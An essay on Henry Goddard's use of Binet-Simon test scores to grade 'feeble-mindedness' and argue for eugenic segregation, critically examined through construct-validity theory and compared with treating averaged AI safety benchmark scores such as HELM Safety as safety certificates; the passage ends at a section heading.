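# Goddard's classification of "feeble-mindedness" and the use of a single benchmark score to certify AI systems as safe

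## Mental tests, eugenics and AI benchmarks: the background

The American psychologist Henry Herbert Goddard (1866–1957) introduced the Binet-Simon intelligence scale, a French test for schoolchildren, to the United States. In the 1910s he used it to sort people into grades of "feeble-mindedness", a historical category of supposed mental deficiency, and he took a low score as evidence of a hereditary defect. American authorities in those years confined people under that label, sterilised some and deported others, though historians disagree about how much the test scores influenced these decisions.

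Test scores now also inform judgements about artificial intelligence (AI). Developers and outside researchers run AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule. Some measure safety-related behaviour, such as how often a system refuses to help with a crime. Goddard's classification and the use of these benchmarks both raise the question of when an institution may act on a score as if it were the thing the score stands for. The comparison has limits, including that nobody offers a safety benchmark score as a measure of inherited worth.

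### The Binet-Simon scale

The scale grew out of a problem in French schools. Alfred Binet (1857–1911) was a psychologist in Paris, and Théodore Simon was a young physician who had worked with children whom doctors then called retarded. In October 1904 the Minister of Public Instruction set up a commission on the schooling of such children. Binet and Simon describe its work in *The Development of Intelligence in Children* (1916), an English edition of their papers that Goddard edited after Binet's death. The commission decided that a child could move from an ordinary school to a special class only after an examiner certified that the child could not profit from ordinary teaching to an average degree. It did not say how to carry out the examination, and existing medical practice gave little help. One asylum physician reported a child whose four certificates each gave a different label: imbecile,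 idiot, feeble-minded and degenerate.

Binet and Simon responded in 1905 with thirty short tests in rough order of difficulty. In the easiest, the child turns his head to follow a lighted match, and in the hardest, he explains the difference between abstract words such as boredom and weariness (Minton, 1998). Binet wrote in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905) that the purpose was to learn "whether he is normal or retarded" at the time of the test, not to predict his future.

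In 1908 Binet and Simon regrouped the tests by age, from three to thirteen. They assigned each test to the age at which most children passed it (75 per cent, according to Minton). For example, three-year-olds could not count four coins, half of the four-year-olds could, and at five only children whom Binet and Simon considered retarded failed, so it became a test for age five. They then tried the whole scale on 203 Paris schoolchildren. Of these, 103 scored at the level for their age, 44 above it and 56 below, and only 14 were two or more years above or below. Such results from a reference group, with which an examiner compares a person's score, are called norms. The children in this group all came from working-class families, which Binet and Simon emphasised.

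To score a child, the examiner finds the highest age at which the child passes every test, allowing one failure. He then adds one year if the child has passed at least five tests from higher ages, or two years for at least ten. The rule's inventors stressed that it was a convention. They gave the example of René, a boy of seven. He passed seven of the eight tests for his age, including repeating five digits and copying a diamond, but did not know a five-franc coin. That put him at level seven. He also passed eight tests for ages eight, nine and ten, among them counting backwards and putting five weights in order, which added one year and gave him a mental level of eight. Another seven-year-old, whom they examined straight after him, had a mental level of five.

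American translators called this level the mental age, meaning the age at which an average child passes the tests that the person passed. Minton notes that the phrase suggested an orderly progression of development that Binet had not intended. Later testers divided mental age by chronological age and multiplied by 100 to obtain the intelligence quotient, or IQ. By that formula, René's IQ would be 8/7 × 100, or about 114. A present-day IQ instead compares a person's score with those of others of the same age.

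Binet and Simon intended their scale for pupils whom *Mentally Defective Children* describes as not good enough for the ordinary school and not bad enough for the asylum. They estimated that these children made up about 5 per cent of pupils, and wanted special classes small enough for individual teaching, which would prepare them to earn a living. Teachers were to pick out the cases, school inspectors were to act as referees, and doctors were to examine the children's health, so the score alone did not decide who was selected. Margaret Drummond, who wrote the appendix on the tests for the English edition, gives the cut-off as a mental age three years below the child's real age. This counted as deficiency only if illness, missed schooling or something similar did not explain the gap.

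### Eugenics, institutions and Goddard

The eugenics movement aimed to improve the human population by increasing births among people with traits its supporters judged desirable, and reducing or preventing births among people with traits they judged inferior. Eugenicists used "fitness" to mean a person's supposed hereditary worth as a parent and citizen, whereas biologists use it to mean reproductive success. The English scientist Francis Galton argued in 1869 that eminent fathers tended to have eminent sons, and he coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. American eugenicists proposed banning people they judged inferior from marrying, sterilising them, and segregating them, which meant keeping them in institutions where they could not have children.

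From 1848, American states and charities opened residential schools for children they called feeble-minded. Many founders hoped to train the pupils and send them home, but by 1900 many residents were staying into adult life. The Training School at Vineland, in southern New Jersey, opened in 1888 with 55 children. Its residents lived in cottages and worked the school's farm. In 1906 its head, Edward Johnstone, founded a research laboratory there, the first in the country for the study of mental deficiency, and hired Goddard to direct it.

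Goddard grew up in a Quaker family in Maine, taught and served as a school principal, took a doctorate in psychology at Clark University in 1899 and then joined the staff of a teacher-training college in Pennsylvania. When he started at Vineland in September 1906, he did not know how to do research on children's intelligence, according to a historian cited in the biographical entry *Henry Herbert Goddard (1866–1957)*. In Europe in the spring of 1908, he learned of the 1905 tests, which the Brussels physician Ovide Decroly had just tried out. That December he published a six-page account of them.

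Goddard disliked the age-graded scale when he first read it. In his introduction to Binet and Simon's papers, he recalled that grading intelligence by years had seemed "too easy, too simple", and he put the article aside for some weeks. He then tried the scale on the Vineland children and was won over when its results largely matched the judgment of people at the institution who already knew them. This agreement did not show how any of the children would have managed outside the institution. Goddard published a summary of the scale in January 1910, and by 1916 his laboratory had sent out 22,000 copies of its pamphlet on the tests and 88,000 record forms.

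Also in 1910, Goddard tied each grade of feeble-mindedness to a range of mental ages and proposed the word "moron" for the highest grade. He recommended segregating people in these grades, in separate institutions for men and women, to stop them from having children. He thought sterilisation might be too controversial and was unlikely to be fully effective. A low score might lead to a place in a smaller class in Paris, but in New Jersey it could be used to argue for keeping someone in an institution for life.

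Goddard left Vineland in 1918 to direct the Ohio Bureau of Juvenile Research. He was a professor at Ohio State University from 1922 until he retired in 1938. By the end of the 1920s he had begun to question some of his earlier work.

### Constructs, proxies and criteria

A driving test shows how a score can differ from the thing it stands for. Safe driving is the *construct*, the attribute that the licensing authority wants to measure in a learner. Nobody can observe it fully in half an hour, so an examiner counts faults on a short route. The fault count is a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for the construct. The new driver's accident record over the next few years is a *criterion*, an outcome outside the test that the authority can use to check the scores.

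A proxy can fail to reflect the construct it stands for, even when it is measured correctly. A learner who has memorised the local test route may make no faults on it and still drive badly on a motorway in the rain. The examiner's count is then accurate, but the conclusion that the learner drives well is wrong. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) apply these terms to AI in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, where they write that a score that no longer tracks its construct has lost its construct validity.

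Comparing a test's results with an outside criterion can discredit the test. Before Binet, Galton tried to measure intelligence by keenness of sight and hearing, and even by breathing capacity. The American psychologist James McKeen Cattell took up this approach, but when he and his students compared measures of sensory discrimination with academic grades, they found no relationship. Minton writes that psychologists had largely abandoned the method by 1901.

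One obvious way to check a scale of mental deficiency is to see whether low scorers can later earn a living. Binet and Simon looked for roughly this kind of evidence in a very small sample. They asked twenty head teachers what had become of children whom the schools had reported as defective or ill-balanced two years earlier. They could establish the situation of 27 who had left school, and 17 of these had entered an apprenticeship. Teachers had selected the children without using the scale, so the figure does not test the scale, but it suggests that many children with the label could learn a trade, at least well enough to start.

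### How a safety benchmark produces a number

AI evaluators also need a proxy, since nobody can observe a system's safety directly. One example is SimpleSafetyTests, a benchmark for language models, which are AI systems that write text in reply to text. It consists of 100 plainly harmful requests, typically one or two sentences long, on subjects such as self-harm, physical harm and child sexual abuse material. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives "How can I make a bomb?" as a sample request. A refusal counts as safe, and a reply that starts to list materials counts as unsafe.

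The scorer, which is a person, program or AI model with a rubric, then marks the answers. SimpleSafetyTests reports the percentage of unsafe replies from 15 models, based on labels assigned by hand. Kaiyom and colleagues at Stanford University automated the marking when they added the benchmark to HELM Safety, a suite of five benchmarks. They use two language models as judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, partly because other candidates refused to mark some of the texts. The judges mark each reply on a five-point rubric, and their marks are averaged and converted to a score between 0 and 1, with 1 the safest. For example, a reply that gets full marks from one judge and half marks from the other scores 0.75. The model's score on the benchmark is the average over all its replies.

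HELM Safety then averages again, this time over the five benchmarks. HarmBench tests whether a model will help with harmful tasks, including under attempts to get round its safeguards. BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions about social bias. AnthropicRedTeam uses conversations in which testers tried to draw out harmful answers, and XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, which a model ought to answer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives the results for several models as they stood in November 2025. Two of them show how the final figure arises:

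| Benchmark | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Grok-4 (xAI) |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| BBQ | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| XSTest | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.98 | 0.84 |

Grok-4's average of 0.84 includes a score of 0.40 on HarmBench, which readers cannot tell from the average alone. SimpleSafetyTests barely distinguishes the two models. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* page, which covers 81 models, lists it as saturated, meaning that nearly all systems now score close to the maximum.

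Kaiyom and colleagues write that their suite is "not able to designate models as safe" because it does not cover all risks, and they expect even the best-performing models to behave unsafely at times. They claim that low scores help people find the ways in which a model may be unsafe. A safety certificate, meaning any formal statement that a system is safe enough for a stated use, requires a further inference from the average score, and whoever issues the certificate has to justify that inference.

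## How Goddard turned a mental age into a verdict of hereditary unfitness

Goddard, too, needed more than a score on the Binet test to recommend that a child never become a parent. He relied on four claims. He held that the child's mental age fixed the grade of feeble-mindedness, that the grade fixed how much responsibility the child could ever bear for his own conduct, that the defect usually came from the parents, and that people with a hereditary defect ought not to have children. He argued for these claims mainly in two books: *The Kallikak Family* (1912), a short account of one family for general readers, and *Feeble-Mindedness* (1914), a report of some 600 pages on 327 families.

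### From score to grade

In 1910 the American Association for the Study of the Feeble-Minded adopted a tentative new classification, in which the mental age decided the grade. Goddard gives it as follows:

| Grade | Mental age |
|---|---|
| Idiot | up to and including 2 |
| Imbecile | 3 to 7 |
| Moron | 7 or 8 to 12 |

Goddard himself is inconsistent about the lower limit of the moron grade. In the opening chapter he sets it at a mental age of seven, although his imbecile grade already includes that age, and in the last chapter he sets it at eight.

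Goddard defined his 1910 grades by mental age. Many later accounts define them by IQ, with idiots below about 25, imbeciles from there to 50 and morons from 50 to 70, although the German psychologist William Stern did not propose the quotient until 1912. The choice of measure affects who falls into which grade. A boy of eight with a mental age of seven has an IQ of 88 and is an ordinary pupil, while a man of thirty with the same mental age was an imbecile under the 1910 scheme. The grades therefore fit only people whose minds have stopped developing, and an examiner who graded a child had to predict where the child's development would stop. Goddard describes a boy whom his laboratory at first considered merely backward, because he was not far enough behind for his age. Three years later the boy's mental age had not changed, which left him more than three years behind, and Goddard classed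 him as mentally defective.

The association needed a new word because "feeble-minded" already had two meanings. In England it meant the highest grade of defect, and in America it meant both that grade and the whole group. Rogers explains in *The New Classification (Tentative) of the Feeble-Minded* (1910), an editorial in the association's journal, that the committee could not reserve the term for the highest grade because American states had by law put it in the names of nearly all their institutions. In a footnote to Binet and Simon, Goddard derives the new word, "moron", from a Greek word for foolish. Rogers thought two or three other Greek words might have worked as well.

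Rogers also reports how the committee's supporters had checked the scheme. The scale's results for 400 Vineland children had matched the staff's judgement, which persuaded Goddard to adopt it. The psychologist Frederick Kuhlmann had then examined 150 children at Faribault, Minnesota, with similar results. Since all these children already lived in institutions for the feeble-minded, the checks could not show that a mental age of twelve was the right place to divide feeble-minded adults from normal ones. Rogers wrote that the association still needed results from ordinary American schoolchildren, and he warned against letting people without special training diagnose mental defect.

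### From grade to responsibility

Goddard defined feeble-mindedness by how a person managed in society. In the definition he used, a feeble-minded person has a mental defect from birth or an early age that leaves him unable to perform his duties in the position of life to which he was born. He took his definition of a moron from the Royal College of Physicians, which described someone who can earn a living in favourable circumstances but cannot compete on equal terms with his fellows or manage his affairs "with ordinary prudence". Examiners at Vineland measured mental age instead, and Goddard connected the two with a general hypothesis that responsibility varies with intelligence. "Knowing the grade of intelligence we may know the degree of responsibility," he wrote, and society would then know how to treat the person.

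Goddard thought the testers had found that ordinary prudence begins just above the intelligence of a twelve-year-old. His main evidence was that institutions had recently taken in many children of the highest grade and trained them under what he called ideal conditions, and the children always "proved to be incapable". But residents of an institution do not look for work, pay rent or decide how to spend their wages, so their progress in its schoolroom and workshops is weak evidence about whether they could.

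Goddard compared mental age with practical work. He asked every employee at Vineland what each child did and what each child could do, then grouped the answers by mental age. Children with a mental age of five did only the simplest tasks, those at seven ran small errands and dusted, and those at ten were good helpers at routine work. Those at twelve could use machinery and look after animals, but could not plan. Residents over the age of twenty did not fit the pattern, because they did work that seemed to need a higher mental age than they had. Goddard decided that they were working automatically after years of drill, and he left them out of the classification. Another explanation is that adults go on learning useful skills after their test scores have stopped rising. The difference matters when deciding whether an adult could live outside an institution, but Goddard had excluded the cases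 that might have helped him determine which explanation was right.

Goddard's account of intelligence is also hard to reconcile with a fixed cut-off. He agreed with Binet that a French peasant may be normal in the country and feeble-minded in Paris, because city life demands more. He wrote that someone with the intelligence of a fourteen- or sixteen-year-old could be defective in surroundings that required more, and that someone at the ten-year level could function in a simpler society. If so, no single mental age separates people who can manage from those who cannot. He still kept the limit at twelve, on the ground that testers had "practically agreed" on it.

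Using this limit, he found feeble-mindedness wherever he looked for the causes of social problems. He listed 16 estimates of the proportion of mental defectives among young offenders and reformatory inmates, ranging from 28 to 89 per cent. Several, but not all, came from Binet tests, and some were his own interpretation of the examiners' reports. He could not calculate an average because the reports did not always give the number of inmates, but he concluded that at least half of all criminals were probably mentally defective. He noticed that more expert examiners reported higher percentages. He took this to mean that experts recognised morons whom others missed, and did not consider that the experts' standard might be too strict.

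A Massachusetts commission examined 300 prostitutes and classed 154 as feeble-minded and 135 as normal. Of the "normal" women, 124 had a Binet result: 17 had a mental age of twelve, 71 of eleven, 32 of ten and 4 of nine. Under the 1910 scheme, all 124 counted as morons. The commission had evidently considered more than the score when it classed them as normal. Goddard reprinted the figures in a footnote and called the commission "ultraconservative".

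His best-known example of a moron was a young woman at Vineland whom he called Deborah Kallikak, and he prints long extracts from her records. She was born in an almshouse and came to the Training School in 1897, aged eight, after two successive husbands of her mother had refused to support her. She was admitted because she did not get on well at school and "might possibly be feeble-minded". The first Binet result in Goddard's account came more than twelve years later, in April 1910, and gave her a mental age of nine. Three more tests in 1911 gave the same result.

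By then Deborah could run an electric sewing machine, cook, and make and embroider her own clothes. She had built a large carved chair with little help, shown another resident how to upholster one, and played the second cornet part in about 25 pieces. She sometimes took charge of a group of children. She was poor at reading, spelling and arithmetic. When a visiting scientist asked her to subtract 3 from 12, she got it right and explained with delight that she had counted on her fingers. But when Goddard's staff asked how many things she would have left if she had eight and gave away two, she answered five.

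Goddard concluded that if she left Vineland she would at once fall prey to "evil men or evil women" and lead a vicious and criminal life, for which she would not be responsible. Nobody had tested this prediction, since she had lived there from the age of eight. He then said that heredity accounted for such a person.

### From grade to heredity

For the 1914 book, Goddard investigated every Vineland child whose home was close enough for his staff to visit. He sorted the 327 families by the apparent cause of the child's condition:

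| Group | Case numbers | Families |
|---|---|---|
| Hereditary | 1–164 | 164 |
| Probably hereditary | 165–198 | 34 |
| Neuropathic ancestry (nervous or mental illness in the family) | 199–235 | 37 |
| Accident (including disease) | 236–292 | 57 |
| No assignable cause | 293–300 | 8 |
| Unclassified | 301–327 | 27 |

Goddard gave the share of hereditary cases as 54.6 per cent, leaving out the 27 families he could not classify. With those families included, the share is 50 per cent, or 61 per cent if one adds the probable cases. He assigned children to the hereditary group because of what his staff reported about their relatives and did not treat a low score alone as proof of heredity, so his argument depends on how the staff got their information.

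Almost all the information about the families came from field workers. Parents and doctors had filled in questionnaires, but the answers were too incomplete, so in November 1909 Goddard hired Elizabeth Kite, and later two other women, to visit the families. Kite spent several weeks at Vineland getting to know the children and learning the grades of defect. She then visited parents with a card from the superintendent and news of their child, let them talk, and wrote down what they said about relatives who might be feeble-minded, alcoholic, insane or dependent on charity. The field workers had instructions to record both sides when evidence conflicted and to look for corroboration.

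Goddard's field workers judged most relatives without any test. His charts show 1,918 feeble-minded people, of whom only 377 had ever been in an institution, Vineland included. For relatives they met, the field workers relied on observation and the opinion of neighbours. For those who were absent or dead, they compared other people's memories of the person with the roughly 400 residents they knew at Vineland, and decided whom the person resembled. Goddard thought this reliable. He quotes an old farmer who remembered Martin Kallikak, an ancestor of Deborah, as "simple", kind and so fond of cider that he used to roll off a neighbour's porch. Goddard then asks whether anyone can doubt that Martin was feeble-minded. He adds that physicians have concluded on much weaker evidence that Napoleon and Julius Caesar were epileptic.

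This is a poor way to identify a moron, though it may be a fair way to identify someone with a severe disability, whom a whole village would remember. By Goddard's own account, morons often look normal and speak fluently, and nobody recognized them as a distinct type until psychologists began to test intelligence. Yet his field workers diagnosed morons from conversations about them. A typical informant would say that a man "was all right, but he was never able to get along", and the field worker would ask questions until she was satisfied that the reason was a lack of intelligence. Goddard admitted that mistakes were possible, but he said that his staff gave people the benefit of the doubt and that the charts therefore showed too few feeble-minded relatives.

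To check the work, Goddard sometimes had a second field worker investigate the same family independently, and he went along on some visits himself. Most of the changes that followed were from "undetermined" to "feeble-minded" or from "normal" to "questionable", which he took as proof that the original classifications were cautious. But the checkers used the same method, and they knew that each family had a child at Vineland. Their agreement shows that people with the same training and expectations reached similar verdicts.

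The physician H. C. Stevens, who directed a psychopathic laboratory at the University of Chicago, raised this problem in his review *Eugenics and Feeblemindedness* (1915). He argued that poverty and dependence can make adults look mentally deficient to unskilled observers, and that judgements about the dead are even less secure. He also objected that even if every label were correct, a condition can run in a family without being hereditary. Syphilis can pass from mother to child before birth and damage the brain, and bleeding at birth or an inflammation of the brain can leave a child permanently disabled. Field workers who asked neighbours about a grandfather could not rule out these causes.

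Stevens also overstated his own case. He cited an 1890 study of 100 brains of mental defectives as showing disease in 82, but 16 of those were listed only as undeveloped. He attributed at least a quarter of all feeble-mindedness to syphilis, based on blood tests in institutions. In most of the studies he listed, between 11 and 50 per cent of the results were positive. The largest study, of about 2,000 people in Denmark, found only 1.5 per cent, which he attributed to local conditions. His review gives good reasons to doubt Goddard's explanation but does not establish another.

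Goddard thought twins offered an almost ideal test of heredity against environment. In four families on his charts, one twin was normal and the other feeble-minded. Twins share a womb and usually a home, so he argued that only a difference in inheritance could explain the contrast. But a difficult delivery or a childhood infection can injure one twin and spare the other. Four pairs, without medical evidence about their births and illnesses, could not show whether heredity was the cause.

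### The Kallikak family

Goddard's most famous evidence came from Deborah's relatives, whom he called the Kallikaks, a name he made up from the Greek words for good and bad. In the story Kite pieced together over two years, a young soldier of good family, Martin Kallikak, had a son with a feeble-minded girl he met at a tavern during the American Revolution, and later married a respectable woman. Goddard counted 480 descendants of the illegitimate son, Martin junior. He classed 143 of them as feeble-minded and 46 as normal, and listed the other 291 as unknown or doubtful. Among 496 descendants of the marriage, he found no feeble-minded people.

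Goddard called this a natural experiment in heredity, with one father, two mothers and two very different lines of descendants. But the groups in an experiment should differ only in the factor under study. The legitimate children grew up with property, education and a good name, and married into similar families. Martin junior's descendants were mostly poor and stayed close to the hut where he had lived, among neighbours who knew the family's reputation. These surroundings could account for much of the difference in how the two lines lived, and the field workers based their diagnoses largely on how people lived. The whole contrast also depends on the tavern girl having been feeble-minded, and Goddard classed her that way more than a century after the event, without knowing her name.

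Goddard admits in the preface that he has made "rather dogmatic statements" for the benefit of the lay reader, and that some conclusions go further than the data in the book warrant. He asks scientists to wait for the larger work. General readers bought enough copies for the publisher to reprint the book three times by 1916.

Genealogists later identified the real family and found that "Martin junior" was the legitimate son of a different couple, so the two lines did not descend from one father and there was no natural experiment. Some of Martin junior's descendants had also done much better in life than Goddard's account suggests. According to an online bibliography of the history of medicine, Goddard later rejected the methods and conclusions of *The Kallikak Family*, and critics who re-examined his data accused him of distorting them to suit his bias.

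### Feeble-mindedness as a Mendelian trait

Even if feeble-mindedness was hereditary, that would not show how parents passed it on. Goddard believed that it followed the rules that the monk Gregor Mendel had found in peas. Mendel crossed tall plants with dwarf ones, and all the offspring were tall. When these fertilised themselves, the next generation had about three tall plants for every dwarf. This happens because a plant can receive a "determiner" for tallness, in the language of Goddard's time, from each parent. One determiner is enough to make it tall, so only a plant with none is a dwarf. A trait that depends on a single determiner is a *unit character*, and the form that appears only when neither parent passes on the determiner is *recessive*.

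Goddard supposed that normal intelligence depends on one determiner, N, and that a feeble-minded person has received it from neither parent. With n for its absence, a normal person is either NN or Nn. Someone who is Nn shows no defect but can pass it on, and geneticists now call such a person a carrier. Two carriers can have four equally likely kinds of child:

| | N from the mother | n from the mother |
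|---|---|---|
| **N from the father** | NN: normal | Nn: normal, carrier |
| **n from the father** | Nn: normal, carrier | nn: feeble-minded |

On average, then, a quarter of their children would be feeble-minded. If one parent was feeble-minded and the other a carrier, half would be. Two feeble-minded parents have no N to pass on, so all their children would be feeble-minded. A parent with NN would have only normal children, whoever the other parent was.

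Human families are too small to show such ratios, so Goddard pooled the children of similar couples, as Mendel had pooled the seeds of similar plants. He could use 324 of the 1,345 couples in his hereditary group. The most striking result came from the 144 couples in which he had classed both partners as feeble-minded. They had 749 children, and he had established the mental condition of 482. Under the theory, all 482 should have been feeble-minded, and he counted 476 who were.

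This seemed to rule out a more complicated theory that Goddard had worked through himself. Suppose that normal intelligence needs two different determiners, and that the father lacks one and the mother the other. Both are feeble-minded, but if each has a double supply of the determiner the other lacks, all their children will be normal. There would also be three kinds of feeble-minded people: those without one determiner, those without the other and those without both. If several determiners were involved, feeble-minded couples should have normal children fairly often, but Goddard found only six such children.

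The figure is only as reliable as the labels, however. The same field workers judged parents and children in the same households, often on the word of the same neighbours. Members of a family with a bad name would tend to receive the same label, which alone could produce a result close to 100 per cent. Goddard also had no verdict on 267 of the 749 children, more than a third, some of whom had presumably died young. Anyone who trusted the theory could dismiss even the six exceptions by supposing that their fathers were not the men on the charts.

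Couples who are both carriers pose another problem, because carriers look like any other normal person and an investigator can recognise such couples only through their relatives or children. If 256 such couples each have four children, about 81 couples will by chance have no feeble-minded child, and so will never send one to Vineland. The remaining 175 couples have 700 children, of whom 256 are feeble-minded. That is 37 per cent, compared with 25 per cent among the children of all 256 couples. A researcher who starts from children in an institution has to correct for this difference, and a raw count of one in four in their families would be evidence against the theory.

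The Mendelian account also fits poorly with Goddard's belief that the grades of feeble-mindedness were hereditary. He was convinced that children generally reach the same mental level as their parents, whether that level was moron or imbecile. A single determiner that is either present or absent can explain why some people are normal and others feeble-minded, but not why one feeble-minded family stops at a mental age of six and another at eleven.

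Goddard was less certain than his later reputation suggests. In the 1914 preface he says that the figures had forced him to the Mendelian conclusion and that he was "far from believing the case settled". An early look at the material had made him doubt that conclusion, and he wrote the first part of a chapter on the subject believing that feeble-mindedness was not a unit character. After counting the cases he considered deleting those pages, but he left them in to show how his view had changed. He also proposed, half seriously, that the value of a conclusion falls with the square of the number of assumptions behind it. In 1912 he had asked scientists to wait for the proof, and he then gave them a large collection of family histories and a hypothesis he still doubted. He did not doubt heredity in general, which he considered "abundantly demonstrated".

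Critics had attacked this kind of research before the book appeared. In 1913 David Heron of the Galton Laboratory in London, itself a centre of eugenics, published a pamphlet against the Eugenics Record Office, an American organisation that instructed its field workers much as Goddard instructed his. The Legacies of Eugenics project's page on Heron's *Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect* summarises his charge that "fallacious methods of reasoning" at the Record Office were harming eugenics. Heron singled out its advice that "weakness should marry strength". If mental defect were recessive, such marriages would produce children who looked normal but carried the defect. Stevens objected that feeble-mindedness, like the normal mind, is made up of many different reactions, and is therefore very unlikely to be a unit character as height is in peas.

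Geneticists came to agree with him about most cases. Thomas Hunt Morgan, whose work on fruit flies had helped to establish modern genetics, accepted that several human traits, including albinism and a form of short fingers, follow Mendel's rules. But in *Evolution and Genetics*, Morgan (1925) treats height as the product of several or many elements that nobody yet understood well. On mental traits, he asks who can say how far differences in behaviour depend on a person's physique, on early experience and training, and on the nervous system. He would not even trust questionnaires about hair colour without a more exact standard than the popular names for its shades, whereas Goddard's charts depended on popular descriptions of something much harder to observe.

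A later survey, *Concerning the genetics of mental features*, describes a general consensus that there are two kinds of mental deficiency. The milder kind, which includes most of the people once called feeble-minded, is largely the lower end of the normal range of intelligence. Several rare conditions, such as phenylketonuria, do follow Mendel's rules exactly. Goddard's theory was therefore right for a few specific diseases but wrong for the people he called morons, the group he most wanted it to explain.

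### From heredity to unfitness

Goddard wrote that society must attack hereditary feeble-mindedness "and attack hard", because it lay at the root of crime, pauperism and drunkenness, and because feeble-minded people were passing on their condition. He had recommended segregation since 1910, and he wanted it to take place in colonies, where residents would do farm work, housework and simple trades under supervision. He estimated that the United States had between 300,000 and 400,000 feeble-minded people. The lower figure would fill a thousand colonies of 300 residents each.

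Goddard hesitated at that number. In the last chapter he suggests that many morons could stay where they were if everyone around them knew what they were. Schools would test backward children, teach them manual skills instead of reading and arithmetic, and keep a register of their mental levels. An employer would consult it before hiring a man to run a lift, and would reject anyone with a mental age of ten, as he would a boy of ten. The state would make up whatever the man could not earn. Goddard meant this kindly. He insisted that feeble-minded people were not naturally vicious and became a danger only when others mistreated them or expected too much of them. But under his plan a school test could restrict a person's work for life, whether or not the defect was hereditary.

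Goddard was more cautious about sterilisation than some of his critics implied. Stevens describes it as the practical outcome of the 1914 book, but in *The Kallikak Family* Goddard had called it a makeshift that needed much more research. He was cautious partly because of Mendelian theory, which predicted that if a feeble-minded person married someone with two copies of the determiner, all their children would be normal. If those children married other carriers, a quarter of the grandchildren would be feeble-minded, but some of the normal grandchildren would found entirely normal families. Goddard therefore questioned whether the first feeble-minded ancestor should have been sterilised.

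The theory also implied that neither measure would work quickly. Goddard cites an estimate that about 2 per cent of schoolchildren were feeble-minded. If the condition were recessive and people chose partners without regard to it, the number of carriers could be calculated from a rule that G. H. Hardy and Wilhelm Weinberg had published independently in 1908. The proportion of n among all determiners is the square root of 0.02, or about 0.14, so the proportion of people who would carry the defect without showing it is 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or about 24 per cent. If no feeble-minded person had any children, the rate would fall from 2 to about 1.5 per cent in the next generation, and it would take some fifteen generations to reach 0.2 per cent. Progress would be faster if feeble-minded people mostly married each other, as many on Goddard's charts did. Even so, most of the people who could pass on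 the defect would be normal, so they could not be identified with an intelligence test.

Goddard was prepared to hold family history against people of normal intelligence. Goddard (1911), in *Wanted*, an article on adoption, describes a girl "normal in intelligence, bright, and attractive", in whom even the experts could find nothing wrong. Her brothers and sister were also normal, but her mother was feeble-minded, and he used the case to argue that agencies should perhaps revise their practice of placing such children with families. Low mental ages had first led him to examine pedigrees, but once he had this girl's pedigree, he did not accept a normal result as enough to clear her.

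Eugenicists used the word "unfit" for this verdict, which made it sound biological. But fitness in biology means reproductive success, and eugenicists worried that the "unfit" were having too many children. By the biological definition, that would make the "unfit" the fittest members of the population. Goddard reported that the supposed illegitimate son of Martin Kallikak had 480 known descendants, almost as many as all the legitimate children together. A biologist would count that as high fitness, but Goddard presented it as a warning. The theory of natural selection therefore could not provide the eugenicists' verdict. They first had to decide which traits were worth having, and neither a test score nor a pedigree chart is evidence for that kind of value judgement.

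## What construct validity requires and where Goddard's inference fails

Goddard needed separate evidence for each step from a test score to a verdict of unfitness. Psychologists later worked out what evidence such claims require, but several of Goddard's contemporaries had already asked him for it.

### Four accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* for testers who have no fully satisfactory criterion against which to check their scores. An employer who uses a test with wooden blocks to predict good work can compare the scores with the work, and need not care what the test measures. A psychologist who says that a test measures anxiety is claiming more than that it predicts an outcome. Suppose that students with high scores also have sweatier palms when told that they have failed an exam. The test could be measuring anxiety or academic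 ambition. If it measures anxiety, high scorers should seem tense to people who live with them, and patients with anxiety disorders should score higher than other people. If it measures ambition, scores should be related to the careers that students hope for. In Cronbach and Meehl's invented example, the predictions based on anxiety come true and those based on ambition fail, so anxiety is the better interpretation of the scores.

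Cronbach and Meehl called such a web of predictions a *nomological network*. Trochim's *The Nomological Network* explains that the adjective comes from Greek and means "lawful". The more of these predictions researchers have checked, the better their grounds for saying that the test measures the construct.

Samuel Messick, an American specialist in educational testing, broadened the concept of validity in a 1989 handbook chapter. He defined it as a judgement about how well evidence and theory support both the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they take. An evaluator therefore has to look at the consequences of those actions. If a school moves children into a class for the mentally deficient based on a test score, and many of them turn out only to read badly, the wrong placements are evidence that the score partly measures reading.

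Beginning in 1992, Michael Kane proposed that testers write out the whole argument that leads from a person's answers to the decision, and then examine its weakest assumptions. To justify placing a child in a special class, a school would have to show that the examiner marked the answers correctly, that the child would do about as well on similar questions another day, that the score reflects how the child copes with lessons, and that the special class would help. Good evidence for one claim cannot make up for a failure in another.

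Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden thought validity theory had become too complicated, and in *The concept of validity* (2004) they proposed two conditions. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and if differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores. Correlations are not enough to make a test valid, however many there are.

These theorists disagree about what can be valid. Borsboom and his colleagues apply the term to the test itself, so a test that measures a child's intelligence well remains valid even if a court misuses the result. Messick and Kane apply it to the interpretation and use of the scores, so they would count the court's misuse against validity. Theorists also disagree about nomological networks, which Cronbach and Meehl relied on and *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* recommends replacing with ordinary methods for evaluating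 scientific theories.

Goddard's inference fails on both Borsboom's and Kane's accounts of validity. Goddard had accepted that the same peasant could be normal in the country and feeble-minded in Paris. A condition that depends on where a man lives in this way cannot be what causes his test score, so the test fails Borsboom's conditions as a measure of feeble-mindedness, although it might meet them as a measure of intelligence. On Kane's account, the same problem is a missing link between the score and the man's ability to manage his affairs.

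### What the score could show about a child

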